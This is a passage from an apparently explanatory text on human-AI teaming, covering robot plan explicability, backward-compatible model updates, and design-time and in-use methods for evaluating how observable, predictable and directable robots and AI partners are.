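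| Cheapest for the robot | 2.5 | 5.5 |
| Compromise | 1 | 8.5 |
| What the person expects | 0 | 16 |

If all three plans were available on one map with these values, the robot would follow the expected plan when α was below about 0.13, the compromise plan when α was between about 0.13 and 0.5, and its lowest-cost plan when α was above 0.5. The expected plan would have nearly three times the cost of the lowest-cost plan, but the robot could avoid most of that increase by choosing the compromise and explaining a single fact.

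The formula leaves out the person's effort. The 27 participants judged whether each plan was the best possible and could give up a small number of points for an explanation. They asked for fewer explanations when plans matched their expectations, but still asked about a third of the time. The compromise plans needed shorter explanations than the robot's optimal plans but prompted about as many requests, because both kinds of plan looked wrong on the participants' maps.

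The method also assumes that the robot knows what the person believes and that the person can plan as well as the robot can. In 2017, it took more than 90 minutes on one test problem with ten differences between the robot's knowledge and the person's. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book on planning with people in mind, relaxes one requirement by adding a penalty for any surprise that remains after the explanation. The robot can then leave a minor oddity unexplained if explaining it would take more effort than it is worth.

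Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati also consider a robot that can perform new manoeuvres after a software update. It could introduce a few at a time and otherwise keep to its old, less efficient behaviour. Users would have time to adjust but would have to wait for some of the benefits.

### Updates that change where mistakes occur

*Updates in Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) studies what happens when an update makes a system more accurate but violates its users' expectations. A shorter version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose software predicts which patients will return to hospital. The software is 95% accurate, and after a year the doctor has learned that she can trust it for elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98% accurate but makes mistakes on elderly patients. The doctor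 doesn't know about these mistakes and may make the wrong decision for some of these patients.

Bansal and colleagues borrow the term "backward compatible" from software engineering, where it describes an update that still works with older programs. They measure how far an update preserves the old version's successes:

compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version gets right

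Suppose a search robot judges whether each of 100 rooms is occupied. An update raises the number of correct judgements from 80 to 90, but the robot is now wrong about 8 of the 80 rooms it previously judged correctly.

| | New version right | New version wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version right | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| Old version wrong | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The compatibility score is 72 ÷ 80, or 0.90. This is no higher than a designer would expect if the new version's mistakes were unrelated to the old version's, because a version that is right in 90% of all rooms would also be right in 90% of the 80 rooms the old version got right. Eight of the new version's ten mistakes are in rooms where the firefighter could previously rely on the system.

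The score also leaves out where the mistakes fall and which answers people trust. In the doctor's case, compatibility could not fall below about 0.98, because the new version makes only two mistakes per 100 patients. If both are in the group she has stopped checking, the high score reflects little of the danger. Bansal and colleagues therefore define a stricter compatibility for individual users, which requires the new version to be right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. They use the general score because developers rarely know what each user trusts.

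### A game with a changing partner

Bansal and colleagues tested how AI updates affected people hired online to play a game. The players decided whether objects were defective, with advice from an AI called Marvin. They earned 4 cents for accepting a right answer from Marvin and lost 16 cents for accepting a wrong one. They could instead have the correct answer computed, which earned nothing.

Marvin was right 80% of the time at first. Always accepting its answers would earn nothing on average, so players had to learn where it failed. For example, it might make mistakes only on blue squares. Halfway through the 150 rounds, an update raised its accuracy to 85%. For some players, the new mistakes stayed within the old pattern, perhaps affecting only small blue squares. For others, Marvin began to misjudge objects it had previously judged correctly.

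Compatible updates improved teams' results. After the incompatible update, teams did worse than they would have with the less accurate original, because players had to learn a new pattern of mistakes. Their performance later stabilised, so part of the harm was temporary.

Applying the game's payments to the 100 rooms shows how a better system can make a team perform worse. A firefighter who knew exactly when to trust the old robot would accept its 80 right answers and earn 320 cents. If she kept trusting the robot in the same rooms after the update, she would accept 72 right answers and eight wrong ones and earn only 160 cents. Once she had learned the new pattern perfectly, she could earn 360. If the update had preserved all 80 successes, she would have kept earning 320 while she learned where else she could trust the robot.

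The game exaggerates some of these effects. The penalty for a wrong acceptance is four times the reward for a right one, and players had no knowledge of their own to help them spot a mistake, whereas a firefighter may be able to see that a room is empty. On the other hand, the players received feedback after every decision, while a firefighter might not discover for months that the robot had missed someone.

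### Training an update to preserve successes

Ordinary training doesn't take the old version's answers into account. Bansal and colleagues trained one set of simple classifiers on 200 examples and another on 5,000, using data on criminal reoffending, credit risk and deaths in hospital. The second set performed better on every task, but compatibility, the share of the old classifier's correct predictions that the new one also got right, ranged from 0.40 to 0.76. The jump from 200 to 5,000 examples is larger than in many real updates, so these scores don't show how often a typical update would break this many correct predictions.

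To make updates more compatible, they added a penalty to the quantity that training tries to minimise:

total loss = ordinary loss + λ × dissonance

The ordinary loss is large when the new version gives a low probability to the correct answer. Dissonance is the same loss, counted only on examples the old version got right. If λ is 1, a mistake on one of those examples counts twice. Higher values of λ preserve more of the old version's correct answers but leave less room for improving accuracy elsewhere.

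On the three datasets, developers could gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but further gains eventually reduced performance more sharply. Training the new version to imitate the old one worked less well, partly because it could learn the old version's mistakes and unreliable confidence scores.

This trade-off comes from the training, the data and the type of model, because the definition of compatibility allows improvement. A perfect system would be compatible with every earlier version. An update that corrected ten mistakes and changed nothing else would score 1 for compatibility and raise the robot's accuracy from 80% to 90%.

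Developers can also tailor the penalty to the successes that matter to a particular user, as *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) did. For six groups in one dataset, the best personalised versions improved the trade-off by between 3.9% and 60.5%. However, a developer may have to maintain many versions, and two firefighters using the same robot could need different ones.

Bansal and colleagues also considered explaining each update to users, but explaining frequent updates would take up a lot of their time, and developers often can't summarise the changes in a form people understand. A well-calibrated confidence score could help users decide when to check, though classifiers' scores are often unreliable.

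### Updates to language models

The classifiers from 2019 are small and simple by current standards, but the same problem occurs with language models. In *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, Sheng and Lu (2026) studied real updates to open-weight models. They call a change from a right answer to a wrong one a "negative flip". The negative flip rate is the share of the old version's correct answers that the new version gets wrong, and it equals 1 minus the compatibility score.

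An older Qwen model, for example, correctly chose the blue whale as the loudest animal on Earth, but its successor chose the howler monkey. The old models had solved between 43 and 125 of one set of programming problems, and each update broke 10 to 17 of those solutions. The models were far smaller than the leading systems of 2026, and the researchers turned off the only explicit reasoning mode, so these numbers may not apply to the strongest agents.

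Some of the broken answers were in cases that had not been difficult for the old model, so a user who checked only the cases that used to look doubtful would miss them. Sheng and Lu also tried to predict the failures from signals such as the new model's confidence and how far its output probabilities had moved from the old model's, but the best signal varied with the task and the update.

Model updates may be especially likely to break expectations that users never state. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) examined updates to GPT-4o and Llama 3 and found that performance on individual requirements declined in 22.9% of cases. Large declines were almost twice as common for requirements that the prompt left out. One GPT-4o update made the model 48% less likely to produce text that was easy to skim when the prompt didn't ask for it. Stating such expectations in the prompt makes the model more likely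 to keep meeting them after an update, but people often don't notice that they rely on a behaviour until it changes.

An agent's behaviour can also change when its language model stays the same. *RAGFlip* (2026) makes the same comparison before and after replacing the component that retrieves documents. Someone who has learned which questions an agent answers well may find that it now fails on some of them because it retrieves different documents.

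Once users have adapted to a new version, going back to the old one can cause more disruption than the update did. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), language models judged whether search results were relevant. Moving from Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 lost 6.7% of the older model's correct judgements, while moving back lost 21.8% of the newer model's. The set of judgements that both models got right is the same in either direction, so these rates imply that the newer model was right about 19% more often, which is why moving back loses more.

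These studies count changes in a model's answers but don't measure what users expected or how they responded. The 2019 game is therefore more direct evidence about people, even though its AI was much simpler than current systems.

Developers now have several ways to limit the errors that model updates introduce. *Mitigating Negative Flips via Margin Preserving Training* (2025) describes a training method for image classifiers that tries to maintain the margin between the correct answer and its competitors, so that a small change in the model is less likely to reverse a good answer. Sheng and Lu propose sending risky cases back to the old model. That requires keeping both versions available and having access to their internal probabilities, which companies often don't provide.

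Another option is to restrict what an update can change. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes a method that lets a model decline questions it can't answer from an image. The model can only keep its existing answer or abstain, with a threshold set to limit how many correct answers are lost. When one is lost, the user sees a refusal instead of a new mistake and knows that she has to decide for herself.

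## Evaluating a team design before people use it

Researchers found most of the conflicts described so far by watching people use a working system. By then, its designers have chosen the sensors, controls and division of work, and changing any of them is expensive. A fire brigade comparing two search robots would rather learn from the plans that nobody can stop one of the robots halfway down a corridor.

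### Measures before, during and after the work

In the 2015 workshop paper *RT4T*, Johnson and colleagues group measures of teamwork by when an evaluator can take them, and match each group to a goal. The examples in the table are for the search robot.

| When | Goal | What the goal means | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design time | Adaptability potential | The team could do its work in different ways | How many ways does the team have to detect a closed door? |
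| Run time | Resilience | The team notices problems and opportunities as it works, and changes its roles, resources or goals to suit | When the camera fails, does the team switch to another sensor? |
| After the activity | Robustness | The team stays effective across tasks and conditions | How many people does the team find in smoke, and how many in clear air? |

Design-time measures include flexibility (how many options the team has), capacity (how much it can handle at once) and competence (how accurately it can do something). A small change in wording can change whether a question is only about the design. "Who could assist you?" is about the design, but "Who could assist you right now?" also depends on what everyone is doing.

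Johnson and colleagues explain the need for all three groups of measures with an example of two robots that each finish a course in five minutes. The second robot has twice the top speed but makes several bad route choices. The robots look equal if only their finishing times are compared, but the full set of measures would show that better navigation could make the second robot much faster.

Teams can get equal results even when one demands more of a person's attention. Two firefighters might search a house equally fast, though one has a robot that shows its position and the other has to constantly check where hers has gone. The second firefighter has less attention to spare if a ceiling collapses.

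Plans can provide only design-time measures. A prototype or simulation can add some run-time measures, but only for the situations the evaluator thinks to include. Johnson and colleagues call their scheme initial and give no data on whether teams with more adaptability potential are more resilient.

### Counting the ways to do each subtask

An IA table rates how well each team member can perform or support each subtask. To look for weak points, a designer counts the workable ways the team has to complete each subtask. A subtask with only one way is a single point of failure, and if any subtask has none, the team can't finish the task.

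*Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration Coactive Design* (Zach, 2016) uses IA tables for a US Marine Corps project in which Marines gather information with uncrewed air and ground vehicles. The tables cover a team of one Marine, one air vehicle and one ground vehicle, and list three teaming options for each subtask. Zach calls a system brittle if it depends too heavily on the robot working autonomously and has no other path to the same result.

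If the subtasks follow one another and the options combine freely, the number of complete paths through the task is the product of the number of options in each row. A team with two options for each of four subtasks has 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 paths. If one subtask has no options, the team has no complete path, however many options the other subtasks have.

The count can be misleading when two options depend on the same part. Suppose the robot's software can judge whether a floor is safe, and so can the firefighter, using the robot's thermal image. If each method worked 80% of the time and they failed independently, at least one would work 96% of the time. But both need the thermal camera, so if it fails in one search out of ten, the figure cannot be higher than 90%. A designer therefore has to list what each option depends on as well as who carries it out.

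The exercise can also uncover requirements that link two properties. In one of Zach's examples, a Marine marks the area for a vehicle to scan by moving a boundary on a tablet. A shift of a few millimetres looks trivial to the Marine but could add three hours and a refuelling stop to the vehicle's task. The Marine has plenty of control but can't predict a command's effects. Zach recommends showing the scanning time as the Marine moves the boundary, which would improve predictability without reducing control.

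However, the table has no place to record that meeting one requirement makes another harder to meet. Zach advises the project to spend less on automatic recognition and let a Marine quickly approve or dismiss possible threats. This avoids a hard engineering problem and gives the Marine more control. It also interrupts the Marine for every possible threat, which isn't recorded in the table.

### Adding up the colours

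Baber, Waterson and colleagues (2024) turn the table's colours into numbers, with green worth 3, yellow 2, orange 1 and red 0. They score a simulated team exploring a maze. A leader guides the others, a collector gathers tokens, a gate-user goes through gates, and a neutral agent follows the leader. These are their scores for how well each agent can perform each function.

| Function | Leader | Collector | Gate-user | Neutral |
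|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move through the maze | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Help teammates | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Gather tokens | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Communicate | 3 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| **Total** | **6** | **9** | **5** | **9** |

Baber and colleagues take a low total to mean that an agent may be less flexible during the mission. The collector and the neutral agent both total 9, but they can't replace each other. Only the collector can gather tokens, and every agent scores 0 for supporting that function, so the team can't gather any if the collector drops out. This problem is visible in the row for gathering tokens but not in the totals.

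The same thing can happen when a designer compares whole teams. Here are invented scores for two designs of a search team, each with one robot and one firefighter working from outside.

| Subtask | Design A: robot, firefighter | Design B: robot, firefighter |
|---|---|---|
| Drive to the room | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Find people | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
| Judge whether the floor is safe | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |
| Map the room | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |
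| **Total** | **18** | **15** |
| **Complete paths with one performer per subtask** | **0** | **8** |

Design A has the higher total, but nobody in the team can tell whether the floor will hold. In Design B, the robot can judge the floor fairly reliably, and the firefighter can judge it only with help. If scores of 2 or 3 count as workable, Design B has 2 × 2 × 1 × 2 = 8 paths. A designer who wants a single number could take the best score in each row and then the lowest of those, which is 0 for Design A and 2 for Design B.

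Totals also depend on an arbitrary choice of numbers. The colours have an order, but their definitions don't imply that the step from red to orange is as large as the step from yellow to green. If the designer scored them 10, 9, 1 and 0, the order would stay the same but Design B would have the higher total, 64 to 60.

Scores for supporters are even harder to interpret. Optional help (green) earns 3 points and essential help (orange) earns only 1, so a high support total doesn't mean the support matters more.

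Adding up a robot's scores for observability, predictability and directability can hide a low score on one of them. A robot that scored 3, 3 and 0 would have the same total as one that scored 2 on each. IHMC's second grasping script resembled the first robot, because the operator could see and anticipate a bad grasp but could only abort the script.

### Interviews, requirements and ratings

IA tables rely on designers knowing what the work demands. *Human-Machine Teaming Systems Engineering Guide* (McDermott, Dominguez and colleagues, 2018) has designers start by asking the people who do the work. The guide comes from MITRE, a non-profit organisation that runs research centres for the US government. MITRE's *Quenching the Thirst for Human-Machine Teaming Guidance* had already found that research on people and automation was not reaching the designers of operational systems, and had grouped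 the literature into themes they could use. The guide turned ten such themes into a procedure.

An evaluator first interviews at least three to five experts in each role, preferably for 90 minutes each. The evaluator then sorts their statements by theme, usually assigning each statement to no more than two or three themes, and uses the sorted statements to write requirements. The questions below are shortened from the guide, and the requirements are examples of what an evaluator might write for a search robot.

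| Property | Interview question | Possible requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | When were you confused about what your system was doing? | The robot shall show which room it is searching and any difficulty it has met |
| Predictability | What do you most need to understand about what might happen next, and how far ahead? | The robot shall show its next two rooms and when it expects to reach them |
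| Directability | When the situation changes, what do you need to understand to direct the machine's response? | The robot shall let the firefighter change the search order at any time |

The guide also contains general requirements that a team can make more specific. One is that an operator must be able to redirect the automation's tasks. For an autonomous telescope, McDermott and colleagues turn this into two testable requirements. The operator must be able to change the scan pattern and to intervene if the telescope starts to close its dome.

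Once a system or prototype exists, users rate it high, medium or low on each theme and say what works and what needs improvement. In July 2017, McDermott and colleagues tried this with a prototype for controlling several uncrewed vehicles. A progress bar showed what the software was working on, but some tasks started automatically and users had to investigate why. Users could easily pause or cancel a task, but they wanted a faster way to move vehicles between tasks.

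These comments are more useful than the ratings, because a designer could not tell from a "medium" for observability that the missing information was the reason for an automatic start. McDermott and colleagues found that written answers became shorter and less useful as the form went on, so they recommend going through it as an interview.

The printed form asks users to rate observability and predictability but not directability, which appears only in a final list where users circle the three most relevant capabilities. A brigade that used the form unchanged could give a robot good ratings on every rating question even if nobody can redirect it.

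Even with that question added, the form would rate each property separately. If users asked for more information about the robot's reasons, the form would not prompt them to consider what they would stop watching while reading that information. An evaluator could also ask what each requested change might make harder to see, predict or control.

An evaluator can find some trade-offs by comparing the general requirements with each other. McDermott and colleagues warn that these requirements may contradict one another, because no single system has to meet them all. One requires the automation to match the operator's expectations under all circumstances, and another requires it to adjust its actions as the demands on the operator change. A search robot that takes over the steering when the firefighter is overloaded would meet the second requirement but could easily violate the first. The conflict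 is milder if the firefighter can set the conditions for a takeover in advance, because she would then know when to expect one.

The guide's diagram of related themes is less helpful for this. McDermott and colleagues based it on interviews in two fields of work. Thicker lines mark stronger relationships, such as the one between observability and well-calibrated trust, but they don't show whether improving one theme would help or harm the other.

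*Towards Joint Activity Design Heuristics* (Morey, Walli and colleagues, 2023) argues that the usual usability heuristics need additional ones for joint activity, because machines increasingly behave like active participants instead of passive tools. A stop button can pass a usability review because it is large, clearly labelled and easy to press, even if the firefighter can't tell when she should press it.

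### Team design patterns

A team design pattern is a reusable description of how people and agents can share a recurring kind of work. For each of a small set of possible arrangements, the designer writes down who does what and what each member needs from the others. The arrangements can then be compared before anyone writes software.

Schraagen, Barnhoorn and van Schendel developed patterns from coactive design for "hybrid multi-team systems", in which several teams of people and semi-autonomous agents depend on one another. The patterns give team members real-time information about these dependencies, to support observability, predictability and directability. They were shown to be viable for several hybrid teams. Viability is a modest standard, because a workable pattern may not make a team perform better than another arrangement would.

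A designer can reveal a trade-off by writing two patterns side by side. The two patterns below are ways for a search robot to deal with a floor that may be weak.

| | Ask before entering | Enter unless stopped |
|---|---|---|
| What the robot does | Waits at the door for an answer | Starts a 20-second countdown, then enters |
| What the firefighter needs to see | The floor and the request | The floor and the countdown |
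| What she can predict | The robot will not enter without her approval | The robot will enter when the countdown ends |
| What she can change | Whether it enters | Whether it enters, if she acts in time |
| Main drawback | The robot stands idle while she is busy | The robot treats her silence as consent |

Both arrangements are observable and predictable. The second saves time by weakening the firefighter's control when she is busy. The veto countdown in van Tuijn and colleagues' scheme for naval boats raises the same concern. Rating each property separately might have given both arrangements the same scores, because the difference appears only when something else needs her attention.

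The comparison is limited by how well the designer knows the drawbacks. It also covers each pattern separately. "Ask before entering" may work well with one robot but badly with three, if they all stop at doors at once and wait for the same firefighter.

### Simulating who does what

A simulation, such as IJtsma and Hargis's model, can show what happens when requests and reports compete for someone's time. The designer lists the actions in a task, how long each takes, what information it needs and who will do it. A computer then simulates the work and records when each team member is busy, waiting or acting on old information. The designer can give an action to another team member and run the simulation again.

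A simple calculation shows the kind of trade-off that such a model can expose. Suppose a robot reports its position every T seconds, and the firefighter takes c seconds to read each report. She spends a share c ÷ T of her time reading. If she has no other way to locate the robot, her information is on average about T ÷ 2 seconds old. Multiplying the two gives:

share of time spent reading × average age of information = c ÷ 2

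| Display | Time between reports | Time to read a report | Share of her time | Average age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, frequent | 60 seconds | 5 seconds | 8.3% | 30 seconds |
| Text, infrequent | 240 seconds | 5 seconds | 2.1% | 120 seconds |
| Map symbol, frequent | 60 seconds | 2 seconds | 3.3% | 30 seconds |

With the text display, the firefighter has to double her reading time to halve the age of her information. That trade-off is unavoidable as long as each report takes her five seconds to read. A map symbol that she can read in two seconds gives her information as fresh as the frequent text reports do, with less than half the reading time. A better display can make the trade-off much smaller but can't remove it, because reading always takes some time.

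*Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from IHMC, presents a structure that a computer can run, the joint activity graph. It describes each piece of work with five elements:

activity = (J, s, I, O, B)

J is the set of smaller activities that make up the larger activity, s is the rule for combining their results, I and O are the larger activity's inputs and outputs, and B records which output feeds which input. For "check the room", the smaller activities might be taking a thermal image and judging the floor, and the combining rule might require both to succeed. The input would be the room, and the output would be "safe" or "unsafe". B would link the image to the judgement of the floor.

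These links help a designer find observability requirements. If the robot judges the floor, the image can stay inside the robot. If the designer gives that judgement to the firefighter instead, the link runs from the robot to her, so she needs to see the image. The graph deliberately leaves out the team's members and strategy, so a designer can try different teams with the same description of the work.

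The paper also treats team members as a limited resource, since one person probably can't help two others carry something at the same time. Information is easier to share because it can be copied, though someone still has to pay attention to each copy. If three robots needed the same operator at once, a simulation that models limited resources would show two of them waiting.

The paper demonstrates the graphs in capture-the-flag, a game in which teams of uncrewed air and ground vehicles had to adapt quickly to opponents. This is evidence that agents can use the graphs to coordinate under pressure. It is much weaker evidence about human mistakes, such as a tired firefighter missing a message, because a simulated person makes only the mistakes the designer wrote in.

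Communication has another drawback in the maze simulation by Baber and colleagues. An agent can use its turn to move or to send a message, but not both, so keeping teammates informed slows its own progress. The agents also interpret some squares differently. All agents can cross a black square, so an agent standing on one is fairly easy to predict. A red square holds a token for the collector but traps some of the others, so a teammate has to know an agent's role to predict what it will do there. Baber and colleagues don't report how much time the messages take or save, and they assumed the agents' scores.

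### Whether analysts agree and ratings predict performance

All of these methods depend on the analyst's judgement, so it matters whether another analyst would reach the same result. *Interdependence and trust analysis (ITA)* (Centeio Jorge, Jonker and Tielman, 2024) provides some evidence on this. It extends the IA table to cover whether each team member is willing to do a task and whether outside conditions allow it. For example, a robot may be able to hold a knife but not be allowed to when a person is nearby.

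Five people with experience of human-machine teams spent 20 minutes together filling in one table for a robot searching a burning building. They had trouble with the basic categories. One thought driving the robot by remote control was joint work, while another thought it sounded like a person supporting the robot. Of the remarks and questions the researchers analysed, 23 were about what the roles meant and 11 were about the subtasks.

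The participants agreed on the final table, and one said they liked this. But people who discuss each answer may agree because they persuade each other, so we can't tell from the session whether they would have filled in the same table separately. Their early disagreement about remote control suggests that some cells would have differed. Centeio Jorge and colleagues recommend resolving such disagreements by splitting the subtask further. For example, "decide where to go" and "physically move" are much easier to assign than "drive".

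The paper does report a measure of agreement, a Cohen's kappa of 0.65, but it concerns two researchers who sorted the participants' remarks into topics. Kappa compares the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance:

kappa = (observed − chance) ÷ (1 − chance)

If two analysts gave the same colour to 70% of the cells in an IA table, and chance alone would produce 40%, kappa would be 0.30 ÷ 0.60, or 0.5. Kappa calculated this way counts all disagreements equally, even though a disagreement between green and yellow matters much less than one between yellow and red. An evaluator would also want to know whether both analysts found the same single points of failure.

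McDermott and colleagues say that formal checks of agreement usually take more time than a team has when writing requirements, though they may be necessary if people interpret the themes very differently. Skipping these checks is understandable when the result is a list of ideas to discuss, but harder to defend when a buyer uses the resulting ratings to choose between two robots.

This work also lacks evidence that ratings predict later performance. McDermott and colleagues report what users said about the 2017 prototype, but not whether higher-rated systems led to better results. Zach cites IHMC's success in the robotics contests as a reason to adopt coactive design, but the team's skill and software may also explain that success. A direct test would have several analysts independently rate a set of designs, then measure how well people perform with each one.

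Until someone runs such a test, designers can put more weight on specific findings than on overall scores. If an IA table shows that nobody can judge the floor, a team can check this in an afternoon with a prototype and a weak floor, but it has no comparable way to check a total score of 18.

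## Evaluating a team with people at work

A fire brigade can check a robot's design on paper, but it has to watch people work with the robot to learn whether firefighters will notice when it goes wrong. A slow search shows that there is a problem but doesn't identify the cause. The firefighter may not have seen what the robot was doing, may have expected it to do something else, or may have had no quick way to redirect it. Evaluators therefore need to measure the four properties as well as the result.

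### Comparing the team with each member alone

There are two common ways to judge a joint result:

gain over the person = team's score − person's score alone

gain over the better member = team's score − the higher of the two scores alone

Suppose a firefighter watching camera footage finds 70% of the victims, the robot's software finds 85%, and together they find 80%. The software improves the firefighter's result by 10 percentage points, but the pair does 5 points worse than the software alone.

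*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments with 370 results, makes the stricter comparison, between the combination and whichever of the person or the AI does better alone. On average, the combinations did worse by 0.23 standard deviations. They showed losses in decision tasks and did significantly better in tasks that involved creating something. Combinations tended to show gains when the person was better than the AI, and losses when the AI was better.

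One plausible reason is that a person working with a better system has to know which of its answers to reject. Someone who cannot tell which answers are wrong will mostly replace right answers with wrong ones. In the beer-review experiment by Bansal and colleagues, the person and the AI were about equally accurate alone and more accurate together.

How people and AI divide the work also seems to matter. *Position* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 study by Chen and Chan of people doing creative work with language models. Non-experts came closer to expert quality when the model commented on their drafts. Experts did worse when the model did most of the writing, because its text anchored their thinking. In another 2024 study, by Woelfle and colleagues, people and AI together judged the quality of systematic reviews with 89% to 96% accuracy, better than either alone.

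If a team performs worse than its better member does alone, the result doesn't show which of the three properties is at fault. This comparison is impossible when neither member can do the whole job alone. For example, a robot without an arm can't open doors, and a firefighter can't enter a room full of toxic gas. In such cases, an evaluator can compare different designs of the same team instead.

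### Good and bad predictions

An average over ordinary cases can make a dangerous design look safe, because a good machine seldom fails. In *Empirically derived evaluation requirements for responsible deployments of AI in safety-critical settings*, Morey, Rayo and Woods (2025) deliberately included cases in which the machine did badly. They used joint activity testing, in which evaluators measure people and the machine together across cases where the machine's performance is strong, mediocre and poor.

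In the experiment, 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses assessed 10 historical patient cases for signs of an approaching emergency. They used three kinds of support, which combined AI predictions and explanations in different ways. With every kind, they did better when the predictions were most accurate and worse when the predictions were most misleading, a decline that explanations did not prevent.

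Evaluators should report results separately for cases where the machine's advice is right and cases where it is wrong, because the average depends on how often each occurs. Suppose a robot's advice raises a firefighter's accuracy by 10 percentage points when it is right and lowers it by 40 when it is wrong. If the advice is right 95% of the time, the average gain is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 40, or 7.5 points. The gain disappears if the advice is wrong in one case out of five, which could happen in a building unlike those in the robot's training data.

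Test cases chosen to be difficult don't show how often the machine will fail in practice, so a hospital or fire brigade has to estimate that separately. The failures in the test cases must also be failures of the machine itself. The dispute over the nuclear control room experiment arose partly because a valve failed while the automation kept working.

### Cooperation and parallel work

Two teammates can get a good result while ignoring each other. In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2025) developed a measure that distinguishes this from cooperation. They tested it in Overcooked, a video game in which two players put three onions in a pot, wait for the soup to cook, put it in a dish and deliver it. Both players receive the same reward.

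The measure describes each action by its preconditions (what must be true before it) and its effects. Two actions are interdependent when one player's action creates a condition that the other player's later action needs:

effects added by the giver's action ⊆ preconditions of the receiver's action

If one player puts an onion on the counter and the other picks it up, for example, the first action has made the second possible. The exchange is constructive if the onion ends up contributing to the goal, the giver does not get it back unchanged, and the receiver had not already held it.

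Biswas and colleagues used two kitchens. In one, a barrier forced the players to pass things to each other. In the other, either player could do everything, but passing onions across the middle counter could save time. They recruited 36 students to play with four agents named after their training methods, and 31 of the students took part in the final study. The table gives averages. "Ignored" is the share of exchanges started by the human that the agent did not take up.

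| Agent | Optional cooperation: reward | Constructive exchanges | Ignored | Required cooperation: reward | Constructive exchanges | Ignored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76 | 1.9 | 70% | 57 | 11.4 | 38% |
| MEP | 50 | 0.9 | 82% | 44 | 8.7 | 40% |
| HSP | 41 | 1.4 | 81% | 61 | 12.1 | 41% |
| FCP | 23 | 1.0 | 98% | 35 | 7.1 | 37% |

When cooperation was optional, reward was a poor measure of it. The correlation between reward and constructive exchanges was only 0.19, compared with 0.81 when cooperation was required. The higher correlation is partly due to the kitchen's design, since nobody there can make soup without passing ingredients. The best team with each agent made almost exactly one constructive exchange for every five points, as expected if each soup takes the same number of handovers.

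The agents also did badly with a scripted partner that kept placing onions on the counter for them. COLE completed 0.6 constructive exchanges, compared with 4.4 if it had fully cooperated. HSP and FCP accepted none of the partner's offers.

These results don't show that more cooperation is always better, since the weak correlation means that teams with more exchanges earned little extra when they could work separately. The measure also infers offers from actions, so if a player puts down an onion just to free her hands, it may count that as an offer.

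For the four properties, the count is useful mainly for showing whether the person and the agent influence each other. A person who places an onion within the agent's reach is trying to direct the agent, and an agent that leaves the onion there has not responded. The count can't show whether the agent failed to recognise the offer or preferred to do something else, or whether the person understood what the agent was doing.

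In a preliminary experiment, Biswas and colleagues trained agents on their ordinary reward plus 0.3 times a reward for constructive exchanges. The number of exchanges rose, and task reward stayed about the same. The researchers have not yet shown that people work better with the resulting agents.

### Questions and timings during the task

As in the first RescueBot experiment, an evaluator can pause the task and ask what the person knows about the agent. In the standard method, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique, the evaluator does this at random moments. The evaluator first works out what the person needs to know for each goal, then writes questions with right answers to test that knowledge. The score is the share of correct answers. The table adapts this method to the search robot and adds measures to record while the work continues.

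| Property | Question during a pause | Record during the work |
|---|---|---|
| Observability | Which room is the robot in, and what has it found? | Time until the firefighter notices a fault |
| Predictability | Where will it go next? What will it do if that door is blocked? | Plans she makes around a move the robot then doesn't make |
| Directability | Which command would send it to the basement? | Share of commands that work, and how long they take |
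| Explainability | Why did it skip the bedroom? | Right proposals accepted and wrong ones rejected |

An evaluator who asks people to make predictions about a robot needs a comparison group. If the robot always searches rooms in order, people may answer correctly without looking at the display, so the evaluator should ask the same questions of people who have only a floor plan. A few questions should concern unusual situations, where a simple rule stops working. Asking questions can also change what people do. Someone who has just had to guess the battery level will probably watch it from then on.

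The time needed to correct an error is more useful when the evaluator divides it into steps. Here are invented times for two robots that have turned into the wrong corridor.

| | Robot A | Robot B |
|---|---|---|
| Firefighter notices | 20 seconds | 5 seconds |
| She chooses and gives a command | 5 seconds | 5 seconds |
| Robot changes course | 5 seconds | 20 seconds |
| **Total** | **30 seconds** | **30 seconds** |

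Robot A probably needs a better display, and Robot B probably needs to respond faster to commands. The evaluator also has to report how many people never noticed the error. If only three people in ten notice it, but do so within five seconds, their average time would make a poor display look excellent.

Workload matters because a person may get good information or control only by neglecting something else. Ratings alone can miss this, as in the control-room study with separate displays for the automation. A second task, such as answering radio calls, can show how much capacity people have left. Poor awareness or high workload doesn't by itself prove that the robot's display is bad, since the firefighter may have been attending to her crew. Recording where she looked would help distinguish the two explanations.

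### Questionnaires about cooperation

Some aspects of teamwork are easiest to learn about by asking people afterwards. Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues (2026) developed two questionnaires for this in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork*. The Perceived Cooperativity Scale has 14 statements about how well a partner cooperated, such as "I had the feeling that the agent could communicate its status to me." The statements are based on eight qualities of a good agent, including observability, reliability and directability. The Teaming Perception Scale has nine statements, three each about the team as a whole, the partner's contribution and the respondent's own contribution. People rate each statement in both questionnaires from 1 to 6.

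Attig and colleagues collected data from 409 people in three studies:

- 94 students played Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players can't see their own cards and depend on hints.
- 182 people recruited online checked facts with four versions of a chatbot, one of which simplified the text against their wishes and one of which failed to help.
- 133 drivers of electric cars rated Tesla's trip planner, using only the first scale because the planner has too little agency to seem like a teammate.

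Each student played the card game with another person, with an agent whose rules came from human play, and with an agent that had learned by playing with the rule-based one. Agents trained this way often do badly with unfamiliar partners.

| Partner | Perceived cooperativity | Team as a whole | Partner's contribution | Own contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 4.1 | 4.7 | 4.4 | 4.5 |
| Rule-based agent | 3.7 | 4.4 | 3.9 | 4.7 |
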